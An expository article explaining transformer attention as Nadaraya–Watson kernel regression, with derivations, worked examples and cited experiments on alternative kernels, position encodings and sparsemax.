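# Attention as kernel smoothing and density estimation, and the linear attentions derived from it

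## What are attention and kernel smoothing?

Attention is the operation that moves information between positions in a text in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current large language models. For each position, it outputs a weighted average of vectors stored at other positions, with weights computed from the text itself. Kernel smoothing is an older family of statistical methods for estimating a curve or a probability density from scattered data without assuming a fixed shape, such as a straight line or a bell curve. Its regression estimates are also weighted averages, with more weight on observations closer to the point being estimated. The two formulas have the same form, and researchers have used the resemblance to explain attention and to build versions of it that need less computation.

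### Attention

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors with 512 entries in its base model. The model adds a second vector to each token's vector to encode the token's position, since the attention formula alone does not account for word order.

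An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors. The layer compares a token's *query* with the *keys* of the tokens it may draw on, and the *value* is what each of those tokens contributes to the result. For a token with query $q$, and for keys $k_1,\dots,k_n$ and values $v_1,\dots,v_n$, the output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})},$$

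where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The dot product $q\cdot k_i$ is a score: it is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total is the softmax function. It makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to one, so the output always lies among the values and never beyond them.

The divisor $\sqrt{d}$ acts as a temperature. In a worked example from the textbook chapter *Queries, Keys, and Values*, scores of 0, −1 and −2 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing the temperature by ten multiplies the scores by ten, which puts 99.995% of the weight on the first item. A very high temperature gives every item nearly the same weight. Vaswani and colleagues chose $\sqrt{d}$ by a rough statistical argument. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then $q\cdot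 k$ has variance $d$, so with $d=64$ a typical score has a size of about 8. With scores that large, softmax puts almost all the weight on one item, and the training gradients nearly vanish. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ brings the variance back to 1.

A model that generates text must predict each token from the ones before it. Its attention layers therefore apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to $-\infty$ before the softmax. Later tokens then get a weight of exactly zero, and the remaining weights still add up to one. Each token averages over only its own value and the values of the tokens before it. Some attention layers have no causal mask. In the translation model of Vaswani and colleagues, each position of the source sentence can draw on all the others, and another set of layers takes its queries from the translation so far and its keys and values from the source.

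A single average blends everything it draws on, so a transformer runs several attention operations in parallel. Each of these *heads* has its own three matrices and so its own attention weights. The base model had eight heads with 64-dimensional queries, keys and values. It concatenated the eight outputs and multiplied the result by one more matrix. All of this took about as much computation as a single full-width head.

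In each layer, a feed-forward network follows attention. It consists of two linear maps with a step between them that replaces negative numbers with zero. It treats every token separately and identically, widening its vector from 512 entries to 2,048 and then narrowing it back to 512. Both attention and the feed-forward network have residual connections, meaning that the model adds each part's output to its input and then rescales the sum, so attention adjusts a token's vector rather than replacing it. Attention is also the only place in these layers where one token's vector affects another's. A theory of the averaging step therefore describes how tokens exchange information, but it does not cover the feed-forward networks or which matrices training finds.

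The layer scores every query against every key, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length.

### Density estimates and kernel regression

The simplest kernel smoother estimates a probability density. Suppose $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are independent draws from an unknown density in $d$ dimensions. The *kernel density estimate* at a point $x$ is

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{n h^{d}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-X_i}{h}\right).$$

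Here $K$ is a smoothing kernel, a symmetric, non-negative function that integrates to one. Examples in Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture Notes 26* include the Gaussian bell curve, the flat "boxcar" and the Epanechnikov kernel, which is a parabola cut off at zero. *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances* (Chen, 2017) describes the estimate as a sum of bumps, one on each data point, so it is high where the data are crowded and low where they are sparse.

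The number $h$ is the *bandwidth*, the width of each bump, and it matters far more than the bump's shape. Chen splits the error at a point into two parts. The systematic part, the bias, grows in proportion to $h^2$, because wide bumps flatten real peaks and fill real valleys. The random part shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nh^{d}}$, because a wider bump takes in more data, so too small a bandwidth produces wiggles that reflect individual data points. The bandwidth that balances the two errors is proportional to $n^{-1/(d+4)}$. In one dimension, a thousand times more data makes the best bandwidth about four times narrower. In 64 dimensions, the size of the original transformer's keys, the same increase in data makes the best bandwidth only about a tenth narrower.

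Kernel regression goes one step further. The data are now pairs $(X_i,Y_i)$, and the aim is the average response at a given $x$, written $m(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$. By the definition of a conditional average,

$$m(x)=\frac{\int y\,f(x,y)\,dy}{f_X(x)},$$

with $f(x,y)$ the joint density of the pairs and $f_X(x)$ the density of the $X$ values alone. Neither density is known. The derivation in the textbook chapter *Kernel regression estimation* replaces both with kernel density estimates, taking $X$ to be one-dimensional. For the joint density it puts a bump on each pair, formed as the product of a bump in $x$ and a bump in $y$. For $f_X$ it uses the bumps in $x$ alone, with the same bandwidth. The integral over $y$ is then easy: the bump in $y$ is symmetric around $Y_i$ and integrates to one, so its average is $Y_i$. The factors $1/(nh)$ cancel, and what remains is

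$$\hat m(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{K\!\left(\frac{x-X_i}{h}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-X_j}{h}\right)}\,Y_i .$$

This is the *Nadaraya–Watson estimator*, the kernel-weighted average of the observed responses. It does not depend on the bandwidth in the $y$ direction. Its denominator is, up to a constant, the density estimate at $x$, so the method estimates the density of the data near $x$ even when only the average is needed.

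Bandwidth governs this estimator as well. The chapter *Nonparametric Regression*, from an econometrics textbook, gives the leading terms for a kernel scaled to have variance one:

$$\text{bias}\approx h^2\left(\tfrac12 m''(x)+\frac{f_X'(x)}{f_X(x)}\,m'(x)\right),\qquad \text{variance}\approx\frac{R_K\,\sigma^2(x)}{n h f_X(x)},$$

where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the noise in the responses and $R_K$ is the integral of $K^2$. The first part of the bias comes from curvature: averaging across a peak pulls the estimate down, and averaging across a valley pulls it up. The second comes from lopsided data. If there are more observations to the right of $x$ than to the left and the curve is rising, the average leans towards the higher responses on the right. In the variance, $nh$ serves as an effective sample size, roughly the number of observations that take part in the average. These are large-sample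 results. They assume a smooth curve and independent observations, with a bandwidth that shrinks towards zero while $nh$ still grows without limit.

Statisticians usually choose the bandwidth from the data, commonly by hiding an observation, predicting it from the others and keeping the bandwidth with the smallest error. Czyż (2024), in *From kernel regression to the transformer*, tried several bandwidths on 150 noisy points from a known curve. A bandwidth of 3.0 gave an almost constant prediction, 0.05 followed the noise, and about 0.25 looked reasonable. He then used gradient descent, the kind of procedure that trains neural networks, to find the bandwidth by predicting hidden points.

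### A prediction by hand

Suppose we have three observations at $x=0$, 1 and 3 with responses 0, 2 and 4, and we want to predict the response at $x=1$ with the Gaussian kernel. The kernel's constant factor cancels when the weights are normalised, so we can write the weight of an observation at distance $u$ as $\exp(-u^2/2h^2)$. The shares below are these weights divided by their total.

| Observation | Response | Weight, h = 1 | Share, h = 1 | Weight, h = 0.5 | Share, h = 0.5 |
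|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0.607 | 0.348 | 0.135 | 0.119 |
| x = 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.574 | 1 | 0.881 |
| x = 3 | 4 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Prediction | | | 1.46 | | 1.76 |

With bandwidth 1 the prediction is $0.574\times2+0.078\times4\approx1.46$, well below the response of 2 observed at $x=1$. The left neighbour is one unit away and the right neighbour is two units away, so the left one has more than four times the weight and pulls the average towards its response of 0. Halving the bandwidth multiplies every squared distance in the exponent by four. The left neighbour's share falls from 35% to 12%, the right neighbour's falls to almost zero, and the prediction rises to about 1.76.

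Narrowing the window further takes the prediction to exactly 2, the response at the nearest observation. As the window widens from there, the prediction falls to a minimum of about 1.44 at a bandwidth near 0.9, then rises. As $h$ grows without limit, all three shares approach one third and the prediction returns to 2, which here happens to be the mean of the responses.

The narrower window makes the prediction more sensitive to noise in the responses. If each response had independent noise of variance $s^2$, the variance of the prediction would be $s^2$ times the sum of the squared shares, which is $0.46\,s^2$ for bandwidth 1 and $0.79\,s^2$ for bandwidth 0.5. The first prediction effectively averages 2.2 observations and the second 1.3.

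### Two meanings of "kernel"

The word "kernel" has two technical meanings, and papers on attention switch between them. In the sense used so far, a kernel is a smoothing window, a function that gives nearby points more weight in an average. In the other sense, it is a *positive-definite* function, meaning a symmetric function $k(x,y)$ that equals an inner product $\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(y)$ for some feature map $\varphi$. The feature map turns each point into a vector, possibly with infinitely many entries.

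The Gaussian is both a good window for averaging and a positive definite kernel, which is probably why confusing the two does little harm in simple cases. The boxcar is a good window but is not positive definite. Let $k(x,y)=1$ when $x$ and $y$ are at most one unit apart and 0 otherwise, and take the points 0, 1 and 2. If a feature map $\varphi$ existed, the squared length of $\varphi(0)-\varphi(1)+\varphi(2)$ would be $3-2-2+0=-1$, which is impossible. The dot product $x\cdot y$ is positive definite, with $\varphi(x)=x$, but it makes a poor window because it can be negative and does not fall off with distance.

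Each sense of "kernel" has its own theory. The results on bias and variance above require a window and don't involve feature maps. The constructions that reduce the computation attention needs on long texts require a feature map, whose kernel may be a function that no statistician would choose for smoothing. Some authors also use "kernel" more loosely, for any non-negative measure of similarity between two points, which need not be symmetric.

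### From 1964 to the transformer

Nadaraya (1964), in *On Estimating Regression*, and Watson (1964), in *Smooth Regression Analysis*, independently proposed the regression estimator. Neural attention arose fifty years later in machine translation. The neural translation systems of the time compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted average of them for each word of the translation. The weights came from a softmax, as they do now, but a small neural network computed the scores where the transformer uses a dot product. On English-to-French translation, this raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for systems trained on sentences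 of up to 50 words. Vaswani and colleagues then dropped the recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, and used attention alone to pass information between words.

The comparison with kernel methods is older than the transformer. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier that recognises new categories from a handful of labelled examples. It converts the new image and the labelled ones into vectors, applies a softmax to their similarities and outputs the weighted average of the labels. Choosing among 20 unfamiliar handwritten characters after seeing one example of each, it was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the best competing method. Vinyals and colleagues remarked that with a kernel for its attention weights this formula is "akin to a kernel density estimator". Strictly, a normalised average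 of labels is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, but it contains density estimates. Each label is a vector with a 1 for its category and 0 elsewhere, so the predicted probability of a category is the summed height of the kernel bumps on that category's examples, divided by the summed height of all the bumps.

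## Is softmax attention exactly a kernel regression?

Softmax attention is exactly the Nadaraya–Watson estimator with a Gaussian window if each key also has a weight that grows with its length. This follows from expanding the squared distance between query and key. If all the keys have the same length, the extra weights cancel, leaving the plain estimator. The implications are less clear because the keys in a trained transformer differ in length and the model computes queries and keys with two different matrices.

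### From dot products to distances

For any two vectors, $|q-k|^2=|q|^2+|k|^2-2\,q\cdot k$. Solving for the dot product, dividing by the temperature $\tau$ and exponentiating gives

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k}{\tau}\right)=\exp\!\left(\frac{|q|^2}{2\tau}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{|k|^2}{2\tau}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{|q-k|^2}{2\tau}\right).$$

The factor containing only $|q|^2$ is the same for every key, so it appears in each term of the softmax's numerator and denominator and cancels. The attention output is therefore

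$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\omega_i\,\exp(-|q-k_i|^2/2\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\omega_j\,\exp(-|q-k_j|^2/2\tau)}\,v_i,\qquad \omega_i=\exp\!\left(\frac{|k_i|^2}{2\tau}\right).$$

The keys are the observed points, the values are the responses, and the query is the point where we want a prediction. The only addition to the classical formula is $\omega_i$. Craig, Chatterjee and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction*, derive the same expansion and state that, for attention and Gaussian regression to agree, the temperature must equal the squared bandwidth and all the vectors must have the same length. The length condition matters only for the keys, since the query's factor cancels.

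A Gaussian window of bandwidth $h$ has exponent $-|u|^2/2h^2$, so $h^2=\tau$. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves et al., 2026) points out that the usual temperature of $\sqrt d$ gives a bandwidth of $d^{1/4}$. For 64-dimensional keys, that is about 2.83.

A bandwidth of 2.83 is narrow for long vectors and wide for short ones. If queries and keys have independent entries with variance 1, as the $\sqrt d$ rule assumes, then a query and a key typically lie about $\sqrt{2d}\approx11.3$ apart, or four bandwidths. Santos and colleagues derive their result for vectors of length 1, which are at most 2 apart, less than one bandwidth. The scores between such vectors, after division by $\sqrt{64}$, lie between −1/8 and 1/8, so the largest attention weight can exceed the smallest by at most 28%. A model that normalises its queries and keys therefore needs a much lower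 temperature to concentrate its attention.

The transformer's rule also does not depend on the number of keys, whereas a statistician narrows the window as data accumulate. Training can partly compensate, because doubling every entry of the query matrix has the same effect on the softmax as halving the temperature. The factor $\sqrt d$ therefore sets only a starting point.

When all the keys have the same length $r$, attention equals a plain Gaussian kernel regression evaluated at the query rescaled to length $r$, with bandwidth $h$ given by $h^2=\tau r/|q|$. Doubling a query's length leaves the ranking of the keys unchanged but reduces the bandwidth by a factor of about 1.4. Each query can therefore have its own bandwidth, whereas the textbook estimator uses a single $h$ for all queries.

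### The extra weight on long keys

A small case shows how far the two estimators can differ. Take the query $q=(1,0)$, the keys $k_1=(1,0)$ and $k_2=(2,0)$, and temperature 1.

| | $k_1=(1,0)$ | $k_2=(2,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the query | 0 | 1 |
| Gaussian window | 1 | 0.61 |
| Share, plain Gaussian regression | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Length weight $\omega$ | 1.65 | 7.39 |
| Window × length weight | 1.65 | 4.48 |
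| Share, softmax attention | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The Gaussian estimator gives more weight to $k_1$, which equals the query. Attention gives 73% of the weight to $k_2$, because $k_2$ points in the same direction as $k_1$ but is twice as long, so its dot product with the query is twice as large. Lowering the temperature widens the disagreement. At $\tau=0.1$, attention puts more than 99.99% of the weight on $k_2$, while the Gaussian estimator puts 99.3% on $k_1$.

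The same thing happens with many keys. As the temperature shrinks, dot-product attention moves all the weight to the key with the largest dot product, which need not be near the query. If the keys filled a solid ball, the output would approach the value stored at the edge of the ball in the query's direction, wherever inside the ball the query lay. In contrast, the bias of the plain estimator vanishes as data accumulate and the window shrinks, so its prediction approaches the true curve at the query. The bias formula for kernel regression therefore has no direct counterpart in attention with keys of unequal length.

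For keys with independent standard normal entries, $|k|^2/(2\sqrt d)$ has a standard deviation of about 0.71 in any dimension, so $\omega$ typically varies by a factor of two in either direction. It varies more in trained models. In *Kernel-based Interpolatory Methods for Context Compression of Attention Mechanisms*, Serret and Grigori (2026) wanted to replace a language model's stored keys and values with a smaller set. They report that $\exp(|k|^2/(2\sqrt d))$ spans several orders of magnitude across keys, which makes the matrices in their method numerically unstable. They therefore rewrote attention in the Gaussian form above and treated the length weights separately.

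They also use the fact that adding one fixed vector $c$ to every key leaves attention unchanged, because every score changes by the same amount, $q\cdot c/\tau$, which the softmax cancels. This is consistent with the remark by Craig and colleagues that softmax attention is not translation invariant. They mean shifting queries and keys together, which changes the scores by different amounts for different keys. Gaussian regression behaves the opposite way because it depends on distances, which a joint shift preserves but a shift of the keys alone does not.

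The length weights therefore depend on where the origin lies. Subtracting $(1.5,0)$ from both keys in the example gives $(-0.5,0)$ and $(0.5,0)$, which have equal lengths. Plain Gaussian regression on the shifted keys then gives shares of 0.27 and 0.73, the same as attention. Such a shift exists whenever all the keys lie on one sphere, wherever its centre is. In 64 dimensions, any 65 keys in general position lie on a common sphere, but the keys from a text of several thousand tokens almost never do. For long contexts, the length weights therefore make attention differ from plain Gaussian regression, even if the keys are shifted.

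Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, interprets the softmax weights as posterior probabilities. Suppose a process picks one of the keys at random and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sqrt d$ to each coordinate to produce the query. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given key was the source is its prior probability times the Gaussian density of the query around it, divided by the sum of these products over all keys. If the priors are proportional to $\omega_i$, these posterior probabilities are exactly the softmax weights, for keys of any lengths. In the example the priors are 0.18 and 0.82, so $k_2$ is more than four times as probable as $k_1$ before the query is taken into account.

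The prior is a valid distribution because it is positive, sums to one and does not depend on the query. But Chedid chose it to make the posterior probabilities equal the attention weights, and training a transformer does not force queries to arise in this way. The result shows what one would have to assume for attention weights to be correct probabilities. If each value is also the average of the information its source would supply, then attention outputs the posterior mean, the best estimate of that information under squared error.

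Chedid also explains why this optimality does not extend beyond the attention layer. A transformer averages the values and then applies nonlinear functions to the average, which is not the same as applying the functions to each value and then averaging the results. For example, if the values −1 and 1 are equally probable and the later function is squaring, averaging first gives 0, while squaring first gives 1.

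### Attention as a smoother by definition

One can avoid the correction altogether by using "kernel" in its loosest sense. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, define attention for a token $t$ as

$$\sum_{s\in M(t)}\frac{\kappa(t,s)}{\sum_{s'\in M(t)}\kappa(t,s')}\,v(s),$$

where $\kappa$ is any non-negative function of two tokens. The standard transformer is the case $\kappa(t,s)=\exp\big((W_Qt)\cdot(W_Ks)/\sqrt d\big)$, with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ the query and key matrices. No length weight appears, because the exponentiated dot product is itself the kernel. The price is that $\kappa$ need not fall off with distance, be symmetric or be positive definite. Almost any average with positive weights fits this definition, so it classifies designs and explains little about why one of them works.

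As a classification it is useful. It separates four choices that the usual formula runs together:

- The *feature space* is the set of things that describe a token. For text these are its content and its position, for a patch of an image its content, height and width, and for an unordered set the content alone.
- The *kernel* $\kappa$ turns two such descriptions into an unnormalised weight.
- The *value function* $v$ determines what a token contributes to the average.
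- The *filter* $M(t)$ lists the tokens over which the average runs. The layers that read a source sentence include every token, a causal mask removes the later ones, and other designs add stored tokens from earlier text or keep only a sparse subset.

Tsai and colleagues then changed only the kernel in the network. They trained translation systems on IWSLT'14, a small German–English dataset, and language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. They scored translation with BLEU, where higher is better, and language modelling with perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 24 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely words. "Separate" below means different query and key matrices, and "shared" means one matrix for both.

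| Kernel | BLEU, separate | BLEU, shared | Perplexity, separate | Perplexity, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | no convergence | no convergence | no convergence | no convergence |
| Squared dot product | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponentiated dot product | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

These are small systems from 2019, and their scores are now useful only for comparing them with each other. Tsai and colleagues attribute the plain dot product's failure to its negative values.

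The last two rows compare the exponentiated dot product with the Gaussian. These kernels differ by the length weight $\omega$, apart from a factor of two in the squared bandwidth that the learned matrices can absorb. With separate matrices, removing the weight changed BLEU by about 0.3 and perplexity by less than 0.1. The length weight therefore seems to matter little in a model trained from scratch, presumably because training finds different queries and keys for each kernel. The experiment does not show that one could remove the weight from a model already trained with it, where the Gaussian estimator would produce different averages, as in the two-key example.

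Wright and Gonzalez (2021), in *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*, repeated the comparison and reported the spread over five training runs. On the same German–English data, the exponentiated dot product scored 30.41 ± 0.03 and the Gaussian 30.32 ± 0.22. On a much larger English–French dataset, the Gaussian scored slightly higher, at 35.57 ± 0.20 against 35.11 ± 0.08. They concluded that a deep transformer may not need translation invariance, which is why users of classical kernel methods prefer the Gaussian.

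The experiments also included a kernel proportional to the distance $|q-k|$, which gives the farthest keys the most weight, the opposite of ordinary smoothing. It did badly on German–English translation, at 19.45 BLEU. On a two-class sentiment task it reached 76.78% accuracy against 76.70% for the standard kernel, a difference well within the noise. Learned queries and keys can apparently compensate for an unsuitable kernel when the task is easy, so good performance is weak evidence that the kernel's shape is right.

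### Separate maps for queries and keys

So far the kernel has been a function of a query vector and a key vector, and on those vectors $\exp(q\cdot k/\tau)$ is symmetric and positive definite. Serret and Grigori write out a feature map for it from the Taylor series of the exponential. The map $\varphi(x)$ lists all products of the entries of $x$ of every degree $r$, with the degree-$r$ products scaled by $1/\sqrt{r!\,\tau^r}$. The list is infinite, and $\varphi(q)\cdot\varphi(k)$ equals $\exp(q\cdot k/\tau)$ exactly.

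The kernel loses both properties when treated as a function of two *tokens*. The weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$ depends on $W_Qt$ and $W_Ks$, while the reverse weight depends on $W_Qs$ and $W_Kt$ and is in general a different number. This asymmetry suits language, because a pronoun's vector should draw heavily on the name it refers to, and there is no matching reason for the name's vector to draw on the pronoun. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, call the result a non-stationary kernel, meaning that the weight depends on learned features of the two tokens and not only on the distance between them.

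A symmetric attention kernel can still fail to be positive definite. Suppose each token is a single number $x$, with query $x$ and key $-x$, and the temperature is 1. The kernel $\kappa(x,y)=\exp(-xy)$ is then symmetric. For the tokens 0 and 1 it gives $\kappa(0,0)=1$, $\kappa(0,1)=1$ and $\kappa(1,1)\approx0.37$. As with the boxcar, no feature map can produce these values, because the squared length of $\varphi(0)-\varphi(1)$ would be negative, $1-2+0.37=-0.63$.

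In general, $\kappa(t,s)=\varphi(W_Qt)\cdot\varphi(W_Ks)$, which is an inner product between two different maps of the tokens and so need not be symmetric. The linear attentions that avoid the quadratic complexity of the softmax need only a factorisation of this kind, but much of the classical theory of learning with kernels requires symmetry.

That theory concerns *Mercer kernels*, or symmetric positive-definite kernels. Wright and Gonzalez list what such a kernel guarantees. It defines a Hilbert space of functions (a space with an inner product) in which a function's value at a point is its inner product with the kernel centred there. Fitting a function from that space to data, as a support vector machine does, is a convex problem, so any locally best solution is also globally best. By the representer theorem, the best fit is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the data points, so the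 search over an infinite space reduces to finding one coefficient per data point.

When a kernel is neither symmetric nor positive definite, convexity is not guaranteed and no single Hilbert space corresponds to the kernel. Wright and Gonzalez instead use a pair of Banach spaces, which have a notion of length but need not have an inner product. One space contains functions of the query token, the other contains functions of the key token, and a bilinear pairing connects them. Wright and Gonzalez prove two theorems in this setting.

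The first is a new representer theorem for problems with a target number for every pair of tokens. Under conditions on the two spaces, there is a unique best pair of functions, and the *derivative of the norm* at each function is a weighted sum of kernels. In a Hilbert space that derivative points along the function itself, which gives the classical result. In a Banach space the relation is nonlinear, so the coefficients describe the solution only indirectly. The theorem also assumes target values for the attention scores, which transformers are not given in training. Their scores change only because gradient descent on the model's final predictions changes the matrices.

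The other theorem assumes that neural networks with one hidden layer compute the queries and keys. With enough hidden units and a large enough dimension $d$, the dot product $q(t)\cdot k(s)$ can approximate any continuous function of the two tokens on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Its exponential can therefore approximate any positive continuous kernel there. A standard transformer computes queries and keys with single matrices instead, though the feed-forward network of the layer below supplies some of the missing flexibility. The theorem weakens the kernel view as an explanation, because if attention can approximate every such kernel, the fact that it uses one places almost no restriction on what a trained layer does.

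Sharing one matrix between queries and keys restores the Mercer property, and the results in the kernel table suggest that it has little effect on performance. Across the three kernels that converged, sharing lowered BLEU by 0.12 to 0.29 and changed perplexity by at most 0.34, improving it in one case. Sharing also saves parameters. Shreshtth and colleagues give the Reformer, a transformer variant designed for long inputs, as an example of a model that does this. The attention weights are still not symmetric, because each token's weights are divided by that token's own total.

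Smoothing theory still applies without the Mercer property, but using separate query and key maps causes a different problem for it. In ordinary regression, the point of prediction comes from the same population as the observed points. A transformer computes queries and keys with different matrices, so a token's query need not lie near its own key, and training can put queries in regions that contain no keys. An average taken in such a region is an extrapolation, for which the large-sample formulas are uninformative.

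Santos and colleagues ran their experiments on Memory Mosaics, an architecture designed without these discrepancies. Each position has one vector, normalised to a fixed length, which acts as the query at that position and as a key for later positions. The average runs over earlier positions only, and the value stored at a position includes information from the position that followed it. The layer is therefore a plain Gaussian Nadaraya–Watson estimator whose observed points are earlier contexts and whose responses reflect what came after them.

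### Position as a factor in the kernel

Multiplying a key's weight by a factor $g$ is the same as adding $\log g$ to its score. The length weight $\omega$ is such a factor, and so is the causal mask, with $g = 0$ for the keys it hides. Position encodings, which give attention access to word order, can also be written as such factors.

Because the original transformer adds position vectors to content vectors, each score is a dot product of two sums and has four terms. Its exponential is therefore a product of four factors: one compares content with content, one compares position with position, and two compare the content of one token with the position of the other. Tsai and colleagues argued that content and position are distinct kinds of information and that a better kernel would be a product of one kernel for each. A token then gets a large weight only if it matches on both counts. They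 compared four designs:

| How position enters the kernel | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Position vector added to content (original transformer) | 33.98 | 30.97 |
| Content kernel × learned table indexed by the offset between tokens | 34.12 | 27.56 |
| Content kernel × waves in the offset, with coefficients set by the query (Transformer-XL) | 33.62 | 24.10 |
| Content kernel × separate position kernel, both symmetric (Tsai and colleagues) | 34.71 | 24.28 |

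In language modelling, how position entered the kernel mattered far more than whether the kernel was exponential or Gaussian. Giving position its own kernel factor lowered perplexity from about 31 to about 24. The symmetric product nearly matched Transformer-XL, a language model with a memory of earlier text, while using a third fewer parameters in its attention layers. In translation, the four designs scored within about one BLEU point of each other.

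Tsai and colleagues also removed position encodings altogether, and the translation score fell from 34.71 to 14.47. When they removed them only from the layers that attend to the translation written so far, it fell only to 34.49. Those layers have a causal mask, so the first token averages over one item, the second over two, and so on. Tsai and colleagues prove that this makes masked attention sensitive to order. The layers that read the source sentence have no mask, so without position encodings they treat the sentence as an unordered bag of words. In language modelling, where every layer has a mask, the model without position encodings reached a perplexity of 30.92, about the same as the original design with its added position vectors.

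They also tested the value function. Leaving position out of the values gave slightly better scores in all eight comparisons, by at most 0.3 BLEU and 0.5 perplexity. In regression terms, position helped decide which observations to average but was not useful as part of the response.

Rotary encoding, a later method, groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different rate for each pair. The dot product of two rotated vectors depends on the positions only through their difference. Rotation preserves length, so it leaves every $\omega_i$ unchanged and affects attention only through the distance $|q-k|$. The resulting kernel does not split into a content kernel times a position kernel, and a key that is close to the query at an offset of two tokens may be far from it at an offset of seven.

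Bunks, Dixon and Di Giorgi (2025), in *Composing Kernel Models with Self-Attention*, started from the idea that rotary encoding captures periodic patterns in language that fade with distance, and they replaced it with a kernel that has those features explicitly. They multiply the exponentiated dot product for tokens at positions $n$ and $i$ by

$$G(n,i)=\sum_{m=1}^{8}\sigma_m^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{|n-i|}{\ell_m}\right)\exp\!\left(-2\alpha_m^2\sin^2\frac{|n-i|}{\rho_m}\right).$$

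Each of the eight terms fades over a learned range $\ell_m$ and peaks at regular intervals set by $\rho_m$, while $\sigma_m$ controls its overall strength and $\alpha_m$ the sharpness of its peaks. Together, the terms add 32 learned parameters to the model. Bunks and colleagues justify the construction by noting that sums and products of kernels are also kernels. That rule applies to positive-definite kernels, and the full product here is not positive definite because the query and key matrices remain separate. The average does not require positive definiteness, since non-negative factors are enough.

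They trained small transformers with four layers and four heads per layer to predict the next character in the collected works of Charles Dickens, a corpus of 13 million characters. They used a context of 256 characters and held out 10% of the text for validation. The decaying periodic kernel had the lowest validation loss, followed by a version with only the decay. Both beat rotary encoding with either fixed or learned angles. This ranking is consistent with the idea that nearby characters matter most and that an explicit decay helps a model use this.

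The evidence is thin, however. It comes from one corpus by one author, with one training run for each design, and uses characters instead of the word pieces that language models normally use. Training also passed each character through the model roughly a thousand times, counting overlapping windows, so part of the gain may arise because a kernel that favours short distances overfits less. Bunks and colleagues call for tests on a larger corpus, such as English Wikipedia, with word-piece tokens.

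## What changes when the kernel or the estimator changes?

Softmax attention is kernel regression with a Gaussian window and a plain weighted average as its estimator. Changing the window or the estimator gives a new attention rule, and machine-learning researchers had already proposed several of these rules for other reasons. In small models, most alternative windows score about the same as softmax on data like the training data. The differences are larger on sequences much longer than those in training, and when a fitted line replaces the average.

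### Windows that reach zero

A compact kernel, unlike a Gaussian, is zero beyond a certain distance. The standard example is the Epanechnikov kernel, $[1-|u|^2/h^2]_+$, where $[x]_+ = \max(x, 0)$. Santos and colleagues derived the attention rules that such kernels produce when all queries and keys have length 1.

For unit vectors, $|q-k_i|^2=2-2s_i$, where $s_i=q\cdot k_i$ is the score. The Epanechnikov weight is therefore

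$$\left[1-\frac{|q-k_i|^2}{h^2}\right]_+=\left[\frac{2s_i}{h^2}+1-\frac{2}{h^2}\right]_+ .$$

With a fixed bandwidth, this kernel is linear in the score and cut off at zero, which neural-network researchers call a ReLU. Dividing the weights by their total gives *normalised ReLU* attention. When no key lies within $h$ of the query, every weight is zero and the average is undefined (0/0).

Choosing the bandwidth separately for each query avoids this problem and leads to *sparsemax*, a replacement for softmax from 2016. Given scores $z_1,\dots,z_n$, sparsemax assigns the weights $[z_i-\theta]_+$, where the threshold $\theta$ is the one number that makes the weights add up to one. To derive it from the Epanechnikov kernel, pick any temperature $\tau$ and take the factor $2\tau/h^2$ out of the bracket:

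$$\left[1-\frac{|q-k_i|^2}{h^2}\right]_+=\frac{2\tau}{h^2}\left[\frac{s_i}{\tau}-\theta\right]_+,\qquad \theta=\frac{1}{\tau}-\frac{h^2}{2\tau}.$$

The factor outside the bracket is the same for every key, so it cancels in the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, leaving the sum of the brackets as the denominator. This sum is zero when $h$ equals the distance to the nearest key. As $h$ grows, $\theta$ falls and the sum rises continuously without limit, so exactly one bandwidth makes it equal to one. At that bandwidth, $h=\sqrt{2-2\tau\theta}$, no division is needed, and the weights are $[s_i/\tau-\theta]_+$, which is sparsemax applied to $s_i/\tau$.

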